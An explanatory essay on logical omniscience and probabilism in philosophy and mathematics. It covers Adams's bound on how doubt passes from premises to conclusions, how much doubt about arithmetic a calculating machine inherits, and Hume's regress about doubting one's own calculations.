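# Logical omniscience and certainty in arithmetic and logic

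## What is logical omniscience, and why do theories of belief require it?

Logical omniscience means being certain of every logical truth and believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. A logical truth, such as "P or not P", is a sentence that is true under every interpretation of its non-logical words. No person or machine is logically omniscient, yet the standard theories of rational belief require every rational reasoner to be. Epistemologists and logicians study what a limited reasoner should do instead, and lately so do people who design AI systems.

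The statistician Leonard Savage raised the difficulty in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), and the philosopher Ian Hacking took it up. A person required to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit first to comply fully with the theory of probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking remarked that the problem is entirely general and does not depend on π.

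In a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd, where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, most people would put the chance at 50%. But unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit is fixed by ordinary arithmetic, so anyone who accepts ordinary arithmetic already accepts premises that imply the answer. LessWrong's wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* uses this digit to illustrate logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply rather than about the world.

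### Credences and the axioms of probability

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certain that the statement is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states them in roughly this form, with P(A) for the credence in A:

- If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
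- P(A) is never below 0.
- If A and B logically exclude each other, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Credences that obey these axioms are coherent. The first axiom requires certainty in every logical truth. This requirement is harder to drop in the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, which derives it instead of stipulating it. In that version, credence is spread over a set of possibilities, exactly one of which obtains, so that the total is 1. The credence in a statement is the sum of the credences of the possibilities in which it is true. A logical truth is true in all of them, so its credence is 1.

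Credence must also never drop from a statement to its consequence. Suppose A entails B. Then A and not-B exclude each other, so P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B). No credence exceeds 1, and P(not-B) = 1 − P(B), so P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, which gives P(A) ≤ P(B). Logically equivalent statements entail each other, so they must have exactly the same credence, however long it took anyone to discover the equivalence. Dogramaci's example is from set theory, where the axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma turned out to be equivalent given the other axioms. Before the proofs, a sensible mathematician could have trusted one of them more than another.

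Because of the rule about consequences, a coherent reasoner can't give even odds on a digit of π. Suppose the digit is even, and a reasoner who is certain of arithmetic has credence 0.5 that it is odd. Arithmetic together with "the digit is odd" is a contradiction, and in standard logic a contradiction entails every sentence, including "I shall win a billion dollars". So the reasoner's credence in winning a billion dollars must be at least 0.5, and the bet is worth at least $500 million. This conclusion is absurd, even though 0.5 was the natural credence to have about the digit. The LessWrong page gives a similar argument.

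One traditional reason to accept the axioms is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an agent has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, so it finds it acceptable to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $105 to get $100. The same reasoning covers logical truths. An agent with credence 0.1 in the negation of a theorem of logic will pay $10 for a $100 bet on that negation, and the bet cannot pay. The argument applies equally whether the agent could have spotted the certain loss in a second or would have needed a century of mathematics.

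Bayesians can relax this requirement without losing much. Some, including Bruno de Finetti, let an agent have no credence in some statements, as long as the credences it does have could be extended to a full coherent set. Such an agent need not have an opinion on every logical truth, but any credence it does have in one must still be 1.

Probabilism concerns credences at a single time. The usual rule for changing them over time is conditionalisation. Someone who learns evidence E replaces each credence P(H) with P(H given E), which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). This means setting the credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If P(H and E) was 0.2 and P(E) was 0.4, the new credence in H is 0.5. Most Bayesians treat probabilism and conditionalisation as their two core norms, but Garber's *Old Evidence and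 Logical Omniscience* treats conditionalisation as one of several acceptable ways to change one's mind.

Conditionalisation has no place for learning by thinking. A logical truth rules out no possibility, so to "learn" one is to drop nothing and rescale by a factor of 1. Yet in 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he became more confident of his theory. He had made no new observation. The rule, taken strictly, says that his credence should have stayed where it was, because a coherent Einstein would have seen the entailment as soon as he had the theory. (The rule also never lowers a credence of 1, whatever the evidence.)

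### Belief without numbers

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, also requires logical omniscience, even though it has treated belief as all-or-nothing rather than as a numerical degree since Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. She hears a hen clucking and no dog. Two of the four possible situations, or worlds, fit what she hears, one with a hen and a silent dog and one with a hen and no dog. Zoe knows that there is a hen, because there is one in both, but she does not know whether there is a dog. In general, an agent knows whatever is true in every world compatible with its information, and believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible.

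If A is true in every world an agent considers possible, and A entails B, then B is also true in each of those worlds, because each is logically consistent and complete. The agent therefore believes B. The agent also believes every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds. Hintikka saw from the start that this conflicts with ordinary speech, since a person may know that p without seeing that p entails q. Later logicians tried to avoid this result by admitting impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic fail.

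Both theories, with and without numbers, identify what a statement says with the set of possibilities in which it is true. Two sentences true in the same possibilities then count as one object of belief, so deriving one from the other gives the believer nothing new to believe. This is sometimes right. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the case of someone who knows how warm it is but is unsure of the Fahrenheit scale, and who says "I don't know that it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". This person is ignorant of what the words mean, not of logic. It is hard to see how the same explanation could apply to the bettor, who knows what "odd" and "digit" mean.

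### Arithmetic is not logic

People often give "2 + 2 = 4" as an example of a logical truth. In the sense used here it is not one. The plus sign is a non-logical symbol, and if one reads it as subtraction the sentence is false. What makes the sentence true is a set of assumptions about numbers, and the standard set is Peano arithmetic (PA). With S for "the successor of", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0, its axioms are these:

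- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y).
- x × 0 = 0, and x × Sy = (x × y) + x.
- Induction: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. (There is one such axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms.)

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 takes one line: SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0. It uses only the two axioms for addition.

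None of the listed principles is a truth of logic. For instance, the first axiom is false in a universe with a single object that is its own successor. An agent can therefore be logically omniscient and still doubt PA. It must be certain of the conditional statement "if the two addition axioms hold, then 2 + 2 = 4", and its credence in "2 + 2 = 4" must be at least as high as its credence in the two axioms together. It can otherwise have any credence in the axioms. Likewise, logical omniscience requires Savage's bettor to have credence 0 or 1 about the digit only if the bettor is also certain of the arithmetic from which the digit follows. A coherent bettor with credence 0.9 in that arithmetic must have credence of at least 0.9 in the correct answer.

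Dogramaci asks whether it was irrational, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, to be less confident in it than in the Peano axioms (PA). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The example assumes that the theorem follows from PA. Logicians generally expect that it does, though Andrew Wiles's proof uses mathematics well beyond PA. If it does follow, being less confident in the theorem was irrational according to probabilism, and Dogramaci counts this against probabilism.

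### How much logic must a coherent agent know?

"Logical truth" in the first axiom can cover more or fewer sentences, depending on the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines probability functions using only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". An agent that is coherent in this sense must be certain of the truth-functional tautologies, which are the sentences true on every row of a truth table. It can still doubt "if everything is mortal, then Socrates is mortal", because propositional logic treats the two halves as unrelated sentences.

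The forum essay *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* argues that a Bayesian needs only Boolean omniscience. To play poker or bet on the next ball from an urn, one has to be certain that the ball will be white or not white, but one doesn't need to know whether Fermat's last theorem is true. A commenter replied with a case from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that spreads credence over all the computer programs that might have produced the data. Suppose one of these programs searches for a counterexample to Fermat's theorem and prints the observed data only if it finds one. Determining whether that program predicts the data then requires settling whether the theorem is true. The essayist found this convincing, but still had some doubt about whether it gives the theorem itself a probability. The answer therefore seems to depend on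 how much the agent's language can express, since an agent that can't state Fermat's theorem can't have a mistaken credence in it.

Even the modest version takes a lot of computation. A truth table for n atomic sentences has 2ⁿ rows, so a table for 300 of them has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Still, checking every row is a procedure that finishes given enough time.

No such procedure exists for first-order logic, the logic of PA, which adds "all" and "some". A machine can generate every possible proof, so it will eventually reach any sentence that is a logical truth. If a sentence is not a logical truth, the search may run forever without showing that no proof exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no other method can settle every case either. For any computer program, one can write a first-order sentence that is a logical truth exactly if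 the program halts, and Turing had proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

An algorithm can give credence 1 to every first-order logical truth by being certain of too much. If it is certain that exactly one object exists, for example, it can easily check every first-order sentence, but it will also be certain of many falsehoods. No algorithm can give credence 1 to all the logical truths and less to everything else. Nor can any algorithm assign coherent credences to all the sentences of arithmetic while being certain of PA. So a reasoner that does ordinary mathematics cannot meet the demand for first-order omniscience, however fast its hardware.

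### What there is to doubt

Someone who hesitates over a piece of mathematics may be hesitating over any of four things, and the standard theory treats them very differently.

The doubt may be about the axioms, such as the induction axioms of PA. Probabilism permits this because the axioms of arithmetic are not logical truths.

An agent may doubt a rule of inference, such as the rule that lets one infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Probabilism cannot represent this doubt, because the probability axioms use the terms "logical truth" and "logically exclude", which have no meaning until a logic is specified. One could specify a different logic, but the agent would then have to be certain of that one.

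A mathematician who trusts her axioms and rules may still wonder whether she carried out the derivation correctly. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Wiles presented in public contained an error, and Dogramaci asks whether some doubt about the theorem might be reasonable even now. Most people who have checked a long calculation would think that a possible mistake is a reason to be less confident in the result. Whether a person or computer made a mistake is an empirical question, so a coherent agent can be uncertain about it. But if the theorem follows from things the agent is certain of, coherence requires that this uncertainty not lower its credence in the theorem.

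Finally, there are statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as Fermat's Last Theorem before Wiles proved it, or the claim that the googolth digit of π is even. The reasoner has no derivation, not even a doubtful one, and must rely on hints, analogies and checked cases. Under probabilism, the reasoner must still be certain of the correct answer whenever it follows from things they are already certain of.

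### Certainty in a machine

For a person, certainty is perhaps a feeling, or a readiness to bet at any odds. In a machine, it can mean two different things. One is a piece of data. A program may store a list of sentences with a probability for each, and the probability stored for "2 + 2 = 4" may be 1. Conditionalisation will never change that number, but a programmer can, and so can any other part of the program that can write to that location.

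Alternatively, the certainty may lie in a rule that no input can alter. A pocket calculator adds with a circuit and has no credence that 2 + 2 = 4. No sequence of keys will make a working calculator give 5 as the answer to 2 + 2. To change the answer, someone would have to damage or rebuild the circuit.

The probability a program assigns to an arithmetic statement can be separate from the rules it uses to calculate. A program could store 0.99 beside "2 + 2 = 4" and revise that number as evidence comes in. For each revision, the processor would multiply and divide using fixed rules of arithmetic that have no probability attached. Lowering the stored number to 0.5 would not change those rules.

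## If the basic premises are doubted, how much doubt reaches the conclusions?

Suppose a program has credence 0.999 in the axioms of arithmetic and uses arithmetic to compute bank balances, loads on bridges and the chance of rain. It can seem that the remaining 0.001 of doubt must affect every result. In its strongest form, the argument is that every calculated result depends on arithmetic, and a result can't be more certain than what it depends on, so a system that is less than certain of arithmetic must be less than certain of everything it calculates. By the same reasoning, the doubt would have to grow over a long calculation, which uses arithmetic thousands of times.

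Some writers come close to this. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the essayist Gwern notes that mathematical proof has long been considered the most reliable knowledge people have. Since proofs are unreliable in practice, Gwern infers "a basic upper bound" on confidence in any belief. But Gwern is concerned with mistakes in proofs, not false axioms. In the forum thread *Applications of logical uncertainty*, the commenter common_law objected that if logical propositions are only probable, so are the foundations of decision theory and Bayesian inference.

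The doubtful step is the claim that a result can't be more certain than what it depends on. A coherent agent is always at least as confident in a consequence of a single premise as in the premise itself. With several premises, the conclusion can be less credible than any of them, but a theorem that the philosopher Ernest Adams made prominent limits how much less.

### How doubts add up

The doubt in a statement is one minus the credence in it. Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) introduces Adams's theorem with a story about three students. John reads in a notice that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying away to an appointment and infers that Dullard will lecture. Mary objects that the notice may be wrong and that Bright may be lying. Either would make John's conclusion false, so it is more likely to be wrong than either premise.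 Jane replies that the doubt in a validly drawn conclusion is never more than the sum of the doubts in its premises.

With d(A) for the doubt in A, her proof runs as follows:

1. If A entails C, then P(A) ≤ P(C), so d(C) ≤ d(A).
2. Joining several premises with "and" turns them into a single premise.
3. "A and B" is false when at least one of the two is false. So d(A and B) = d(A) + d(B) − P(A and B are both false), which is at most d(A) + d(B).
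4. Each further premise adds at most its own doubt to the total.

So if A₁ to Aₙ together entail C, then d(C) ≤ d(A₁) + … + d(Aₙ). If John has credence of at least 99% in each of his two premises, he must have credence of at least 98% in his conclusion. If his credence in each premise is exactly 99% and he rules out a joint lecture, his credence in the conclusion must be exactly 98%. This is because the notice can't be wrong if Bright is lecturing, so at most one premise can be false, and the conclusion is false if either premise is.

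Edgington illustrates the limits on the credence in "A and B" without algebra. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lie lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. End to end they would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. They can overlap by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the lengths are the credences in A and B, the overlap is the credence in "A and B", which must therefore be between 0.7 and 0.8.

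The theorem covers any argument in which the premises can't be true and the conclusion false, even if the argument has no recognised logical form. In Edgington's example, someone thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. This person must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. In a tennis tournament, the same probabilities put no limits on how likely Mary is to beat Sue, because Mary could beat John, John could beat Sue and Sue could beat Mary.

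Edgington credits Adams with seeing the importance of the result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof, in 1966. The encyclopedia adds that nobody can tighten the bound without more information. Whenever the premises are consistent and the conclusion doesn't follow without all of them, some coherent set of credences makes the doubt in the conclusion equal to the sum of the doubts in the premises.

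All this assumes that credences obey the axioms of probability, and Mary asks why they should. Edgington answers with a version of the Dutch book in which nobody has to lose any money. In it, Mary accepts and rejects the same thing under two descriptions. Exactly one of three horses will win a race, and Mary thinks each has a 50% chance. She accepts a bet that pays her £12 if horse A wins and costs her £10 if it doesn't, and another on the same terms for horse B. Together they gain her £2 if A or B wins and lose her £20 if C wins. But she refuses the same package when it is offered as a single bet against C, because she thinks C has a 50% chance of winning.

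### Lotteries and prefaces

With enough premises, the bound no longer limits the doubt in the conclusion. Mary's example is the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the statement that a particular ticket won't win has a doubt of one in a million. Together, the million statements imply that no ticket will win, which is false. This is consistent with Adams's theorem, because the million doubts add up to 1.

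Edgington says the preface paradox has the same structure. An author believes each statement in a book but writes in the preface that there is bound to be a mistake somewhere. If the book makes 300 statements and the author has a doubt of 0.01 in each, the doubts add up to 3. No doubt can exceed 1, so the theorem gives no assurance that the whole book is true.

These cases are hard for anyone who thinks belief is all-or-nothing but doesn't require complete certainty. It seems reasonable for someone who believes p and q separately to believe "p and q" as well, but repeating that step leads to believing that no ticket will win. Kyburg gave up the step. Edgington thinks only degrees of belief explain why the step is nearly right when used once and badly wrong when used a million times.

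### Premises that can replace each other

Adding up the doubts can be too pessimistic, since the conclusion may depend little, or not at all, on some of the premises. Adams and Levine refined the theorem in 1975 to allow for this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the premises are p, q, r and s, and the conclusion is "p, and either q or r". The doubts are 1/11 for p, 2/11 each for q and r, and 4/11 for s. Their sum is 9/11, so the simple theorem guarantees only that the conclusion's credence is at least 2/11.

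But the argument doesn't use s, and leaving it out lowers the bound on the doubt to 5/11. The argument also needs only one of q and r, so either can be false without harm if the other is true. Adams and Levine give each premise a weight that reflects this. They look for minimal groups of premises whose removal breaks the argument, meaning that putting any one premise back repairs it. A premise in such a group gets a weight of one divided by the size of the group (the smallest group, if it belongs to several), and a premise in none gets zero. In the example, p gets 1, q and r get 1/2 each, and s gets 0. The weighted sum is 1/11 + 1/11 + 1/11 = 3/11, so the conclusion has a credence of at least 8/11.

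The general proof uses linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows, but one can check this example by hand. The conclusion is false only if p is false or if q and r are both false. The chance that q and r are both false is at most the chance that q is false, which is 2/11. Adding the 1/11 chance that p is false gives an upper limit of 3/11 on the chance that the conclusion is false.

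Mathematicians often have two proofs of the same theorem from different assumptions. If they think each assumption has a 2% chance of being false, they should give the theorem at most a 2% chance of being false, not 4%.

### What happens in arithmetic

Suppose an agent's doubt in an axiom is one in a million, and it derives a thousand theorems from that axiom alone. If the axiom is true, all the theorems are true, so the chance that any of them is false is at most one in a million. Adding one in a million for each theorem would give one in a thousand, which is too high because it counts the same doubt a thousand times.

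The number of times a calculation uses an axiom makes no difference either. To derive 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 in PA, one applies the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y) a thousand times and the axiom x + 0 = x once. This is still an argument from two premises. (A person who takes a thousand steps may well slip in one of them, but that is a reason to doubt the person, not the axiom.)

Each proof uses only finitely many of PA's infinitely many axioms, but a growing collection of theorems may use more and more. If an agent assigned every axiom the same nonzero doubt and added these doubts up, the sum would eventually exceed 1 and put no limit on its doubt about the theorems. The agent does better to start from its credence that all the axioms are true. If that credence is 0.999999, its credence that at least one theorem of PA is false is at most one in a million.

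A result that needs 1,000 premises, each with a doubt of one in a thousand, is much less safe. The doubts add up to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The actual credence depends on how the doubts are related. If the premises are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If they are all true or all false together, it is 99.9%. If exactly one of them must be false, as in a lottery, it is zero. Adams's bound must allow for the worst case because it uses only the individual doubts.

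A result can also be more credible than the axioms from which someone derives it. If A entails C, then C can be false only where A is false, so

d(C) = d(A) × P(C is false, given that A is false).

Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in the two axioms for addition. Because it has seen people count out two pebbles and two more, it would have credence 0.99 in "2 + 2 = 4" even if the axioms turned out to be false. Its doubt in "2 + 2 = 4" is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, a hundredth of its doubt in the axioms. People seem to treat simple sums in roughly this way. They were sure that 2 + 2 = 4 thousands of years before Giuseppe Peano published his axioms in 1889, and hardly anyone would begin to doubt it if one of the axioms were found to fail for enormous numbers.

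The original argument is right that doubt about arithmetic can extend to its theorems, and that an agent with a doubt of one in a million about the axioms can't in general claim a smaller doubt about a theorem merely because it has a proof. Its error is to treat one in a million as the least doubt that the theorem can inherit from the axioms, when the formula shows that it is the most. A theorem inherits all of the doubt only if it would certainly be false were the axioms false, and it inherits none if it would be true anyway.

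To show that calculated results must be uncertain, one needs an upper limit below 1 on the credence in them. The logician Theodore Hailperin and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson found ways to compute both upper and lower limits, even when one knows only a range for each premise's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the computation quickly becomes too slow for practical use. If there is only one premise and the conclusion doesn't entail it, the upper limit is 1, because all the doubt about the premise may belong to possibilities in which the conclusion is still true. "2 + 2 = 4" doesn't entail the axioms for addition, so doubting the axioms doesn't force anyone to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4.

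In most applications, arithmetic contributes very little of the doubt. If an engineer has 1% doubt about a bridge's measurements and one-in-a-million doubt about arithmetic, the doubt about the calculated load is at most 1.0001%.

### Working conditionally on the axioms

One way to avoid the problem is to make every credence conditional on the axioms, as people who study logical uncertainty often do. Qiaochu Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), for example, discusses probabilities for statements in the language of PA, conditional on the axioms being true. The axioms themselves then have probability 1.

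*Applications of logical uncertainty* uses protein folding as its main example. The laws of physics and the order of the protein's parts together determine the folded shape, but an exact simulation would never finish. Replying to common_law, the thread's author said that a researcher in this position wants to know how likely a shape is given the laws of physics, and doesn't need to ask at the same time whether the laws are true. The author agreed that people do doubt the laws, their consequences and their own reasoning all at once, but said that these applications still needed probabilities conditional on axioms.

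The same author had also asked for a theory that gives the rational degree of belief in every proposition. A rejoinder in the thread was that conditional probabilities can't supply this, because they treat the axioms as having a certainty that nobody can obtain. This is correct, since a credence in rain given arithmetic is not yet a credence in rain. To get from one to the other, the agent needs a credence in arithmetic (A) and a credence in rain (R) in case arithmetic fails:

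P(R) = P(R given A) × P(A) + P(R given not-A) × P(not-A).

However, P(R) and P(R given A) differ by no more than the doubt in the axioms. Subtracting P(R given A) from both sides leaves P(not-A) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional credences, which is at most 1. If an agent has credence 0.7 in rain given arithmetic, and a doubt of one in a million in arithmetic, its actual credence in rain is between 0.6999993 and 0.7000003, so it can safely use 0.7 to plan its day.

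The rejoinder is stronger when the question is about the axioms themselves. Any axiom has probability 1 given that it is true, so an agent that has only credences of this kind can't say how sure it is of PA, or compare PA with a rival set of axioms. One participant in the thread conceded that it is hard to say what one should use to calculate the probabilities of the principles one calculates with.

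### Doubt that every option shares

Another reply is that the doubt doesn't matter for decisions, because it affects every option equally. Suppose an agent ranks its options by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If d is its doubt in arithmetic, the expected value of an option is

(1 − d) × (its value if arithmetic holds) + d × (its value if arithmetic fails).

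If arithmetic failed, perhaps the agent couldn't predict the outcome of any option, and so would value them all the same. The second term would then be equal for every option and wouldn't affect the comparison. The factor (1 − d) shrinks the differences between the options but doesn't change their order.

This fails when some options depend on the calculation more than others. Suppose a lorry driver can cross a bridge or take a detour that costs $10 more. An engineer has calculated that the bridge will hold, and a collapse would cost $20 million. If the premises of the calculation are certain, the driver should cross. If there is a one in a million chance that the premises are false, and the bridge would collapse if they were, the expected loss from crossing is $20 and the detour is better. If false premises would bring only a one in ten chance of collapse, the expected loss is $2 and the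 driver should cross. So the driver needs some idea of what would happen if the premises were false, as well as how likely they are to be false.

The same problem arises with very small risks of very large disasters, the subject of *Probing the Improbable*, a paper Gwern discusses. Gwern also quotes someone who recalled a calculation of the chance that a test bomb would set fire to the whole atmosphere. Suppose such a calculation gives one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that its premises are false. The chance of disaster could then be about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, because the calculation doesn't cover the case in which its premises are false. Most of that doubt would presumably be about the physics, but an agent relying on the one-in-a-billion figure would also need its doubt about arithmetic to be well below one in a billion.

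### The entailment itself

Adams's theorem limits how far an agent's doubts about premises can spread to a conclusion, as long as the agent has no doubt that the conclusion follows from them. The proof relies on this condition at the start, where it assigns zero credence to "A is true and C is false". Edgington says that recognising an entailment is giving this combination zero probability, and she considers only elementary logic that people can recognise. She doesn't want a standard of rationality that only the logically omniscient could meet, but she sets aside the problem of equivalences that nobody has discovered.

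If an agent has some doubt about the entailment, "if A then C" in effect becomes another premise with its own doubt. If the agent has credence e in "A is true and C is false", its credence in C is at least P(A) − e, so its doubt in C is at most d(A) + e. For example, if its doubt is one in a million in the axioms and one in a hundred about whether the theorem follows from them, its doubt in the theorem is at most 0.010001.

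But to reach C from "A" and "if A then C", the agent has to make another inference, which the calculation takes as certain. If the agent doubts that inference too, it can add another premise, but using that premise requires a further inference. Common_law called this a vicious regress and asked whether anyone could then complete a deduction. Someone who doubts arithmetic has a similar problem with Adams's theorem, because using it to find how far the doubt can spread requires adding the doubts together.

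## What if the doubt is about one's own calculations?

A shopkeeper who adds up a long column of figures may be certain of the rules of addition and still doubt the total, because she may have skipped a line or forgotten to carry a 1. Unlike doubt about an axiom, this doubt grows with the length of the calculation, since every step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of a mistake, the chance of completing n steps without one is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 steps and 50% for 693.

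If the shopkeeper is certain of arithmetic, coherence requires her to be certain of the correct total too, however often she makes mistakes. David Hume thought her experience of making mistakes should make her less sure.

### Hume on long sums

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume grants that the rules of mathematics are "certain and infallible" but argues that people can make mistakes when they apply them. He therefore treats a person's reason as a cause that naturally produces truth, though other causes sometimes prevent it from doing so. He thinks people should judge how far to trust their reason by how often it has misled them and how complicated the present question is. In this way, Hume says, all knowledge "degenerates into probability".

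He supports this with the habits of mathematicians and merchants. A mathematician doesn't fully trust a proof he has just found. His confidence rises each time he goes through it, rises further when his friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world accepts it. Merchants with long accounts don't rely on the certainty of numbers either. They structure the accounts to give more security than the accountant's skill alone could.

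Hume then extends the argument to short sums. Nobody claims that the total of a long sum is more than probable. But one can shorten the sum a little at a time until only two single numbers are left to add, and there seems to be no point at which probability ends and knowledge begins. Hume thinks the two are too different in nature for one to change gradually into the other. He adds that if any single addition were certain, every one would be, and then the total would be certain too. Since the total is not certain, no single addition is certain either.

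This is partly right. If someone has credence 1 in every step of a calculation and in how the steps fit together, their doubts add up to zero, so they must have credence 1 in the total. If the total is uncertain, then some part of the work was uncertain, but not necessarily every addition. A person might be certain of 2 + 2 and slightly less sure of 8 + 7. They can also do every small sum correctly and still get the wrong total by losing their place in the column.

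The missing boundary is less of a puzzle if doubt comes in degrees. A clerk who gets one addition in 10,000 wrong should be 0.01% doubtful of a single addition, about 1% doubtful of a sum of 100 additions and about 63% doubtful of a sum of 10,000. The doubt grows with the number of additions without changing in kind. This fits Hume's view that short sums are only very probable, but it assumes that the clerk's doubt about a single addition is above zero, which is what Hume was trying to show. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican accepts Hume's conclusion for the sake of discussion but notes that people may grasp some truths immediately, without a calculation that could go wrong.

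### Doubting the estimate of one's own reliability

Suppose the clerk's records show that 95% of her totals have been right. She may have miscalculated that figure too. According to Hume, she is rationally required to allow for this, then to allow for a mistake in the allowance, and so on forever. Each allowance lowers her confidence. He argues that any finite quantity reduced infinitely many times must shrink to nothing, so "at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

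Hume didn't expect this to happen to anyone. He thought people can no more stop judging than they can stop breathing, and that after one or two rounds of self-examination the thoughts become too strained to have much effect. But he said he could find no error in the argument. He concluded that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning, since reasoning alone would have destroyed it.

Hume probably used "nothing" to mean having no opinion either way, rather than a probability of zero in the modern sense, which would make the clerk certain that her total was wrong. Millican points out that Hume measures the force of evidence by subtracting the unfavourable cases from the favourable ones and dividing by the number of cases. On this scale 1 is certainty, 0 is no opinion and −1 is certainty of the opposite. A record of 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones scores 0.9.

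Many commentators have nonetheless put the argument into modern probabilities. The philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg use the example of Maurice, a mathematician who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Let A be the statement that this is the right total. Let B be the statement that Maurice's calculation had at least a 75% chance of being right, C the statement that B has at least a 75% chance of being true, and so on upwards. On the usual reading, Maurice's confidence in A is the product

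P(A given B) × P(B given C) × P(C given D) × …

If every factor is 0.99, the product is 37% after 100 levels and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000 levels.

Charles Sanders Peirce and W. V. Quine replied that such a product needn't shrink to zero. For instance, 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, whose factors fall short of 1 by 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, approaches 1/2. But the product stays above zero only if the doubts shrink quickly enough, and Hume had no reason to think they would, since people are surely no better at judging their judgements of their judgements than they are at adding.

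Atkinson and Peijnenburg think the mistake is to multiply. The product leaves out the possibility that A is true although B is false. Maurice may be a poor calculator and still get the right total, perhaps because two of his mistakes cancelled out. The rule of total probability, which gave the credence in rain earlier, includes this case by adding P(A given not-B) × P(not-B) to P(A given B) × P(B).

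The same rule gives P(B) from P(C), P(C) from P(D) and so on. Suppose that at every level a statement has a 0.99 chance of being true if the statement above it is true, and a 0.5 chance if the statement above it is false. If Maurice takes B for granted, his credence in A is 0.99. If he doubts B but takes C for granted, it is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.9851. With three levels it is about 0.9827, and with four about 0.9815. Each further doubt lowers the figure by only 0.49 times as much as the one before. The figure p at which the series settles must stay the same when one more level is added, so

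p = 0.99p + 0.5(1 − p), which gives p = 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98.

The starting credence makes no difference in the end. If Maurice began at the top of a long chain with credence 0 instead of 1, he would still arrive at about 0.98. Doubts can even raise his confidence. With conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, and a starting credence of 0.5, his credence in A rises from 0.55 to 0.575 and eventually to 0.6 as doubts are added. Except in special cases, the credence settles at a definite value as the chain grows. The effect of each further doubt shrinks to nothing, but the credence itself does not.

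The value depends heavily on the second conditional probability. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the uniform chain would settle at about 0.09, and if it were zero, the usual product would be correct. When a long sum is botched, the answer is rarely right, which is a reason to use a low figure for the link between the total and whether Maurice did the sum properly. That reason doesn't apply to the higher links, which concern estimates of his reliability, because a poor estimate doesn't mean that he is unreliable. If a botched sum is always wrong, a properly done one is right 99% of the time, and the rest of the chain settles at 0.98, his credence in the total is about 0.97.

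### Whether reason obliges anyone to go on

The repair still lets Hume's regress start, but Millican denies that reason requires us to start it. In his example, someone solves a quadratic equation, gets x = 16 as the only positive solution, and will lose $1,000 if this is wrong. With this much at stake, they would check the answer, for instance by putting 16 back into the equation or drawing a graph. These checks are more mathematics and don't involve Hume's estimates of estimates.

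An estimate of reliability becomes useful if someone offers insurance against a mistake. If the solver has been right about 95% of such equations, $50 is a fair price. If the solver then worries that the 95% is wrong, the sensible response is to check the records again. A second count of 95% or 97% would give the solver more reason to trust the answer. Hume's regress, however, treats any further judgement as reducing confidence merely because it is uncertain, even when it is favourable. Millican credits this objection to Thomas Reid, who raised it in 1785.

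Hume may have been thinking of a message passed along a line of people. Each extra person makes it less likely that the message arrives intact. But several witnesses who separately report the same event make it more likely that the event happened, even if none of them is very reliable. Millican thinks anyone defending Hume has to show that repeated checking is like the line of people and not the witnesses.

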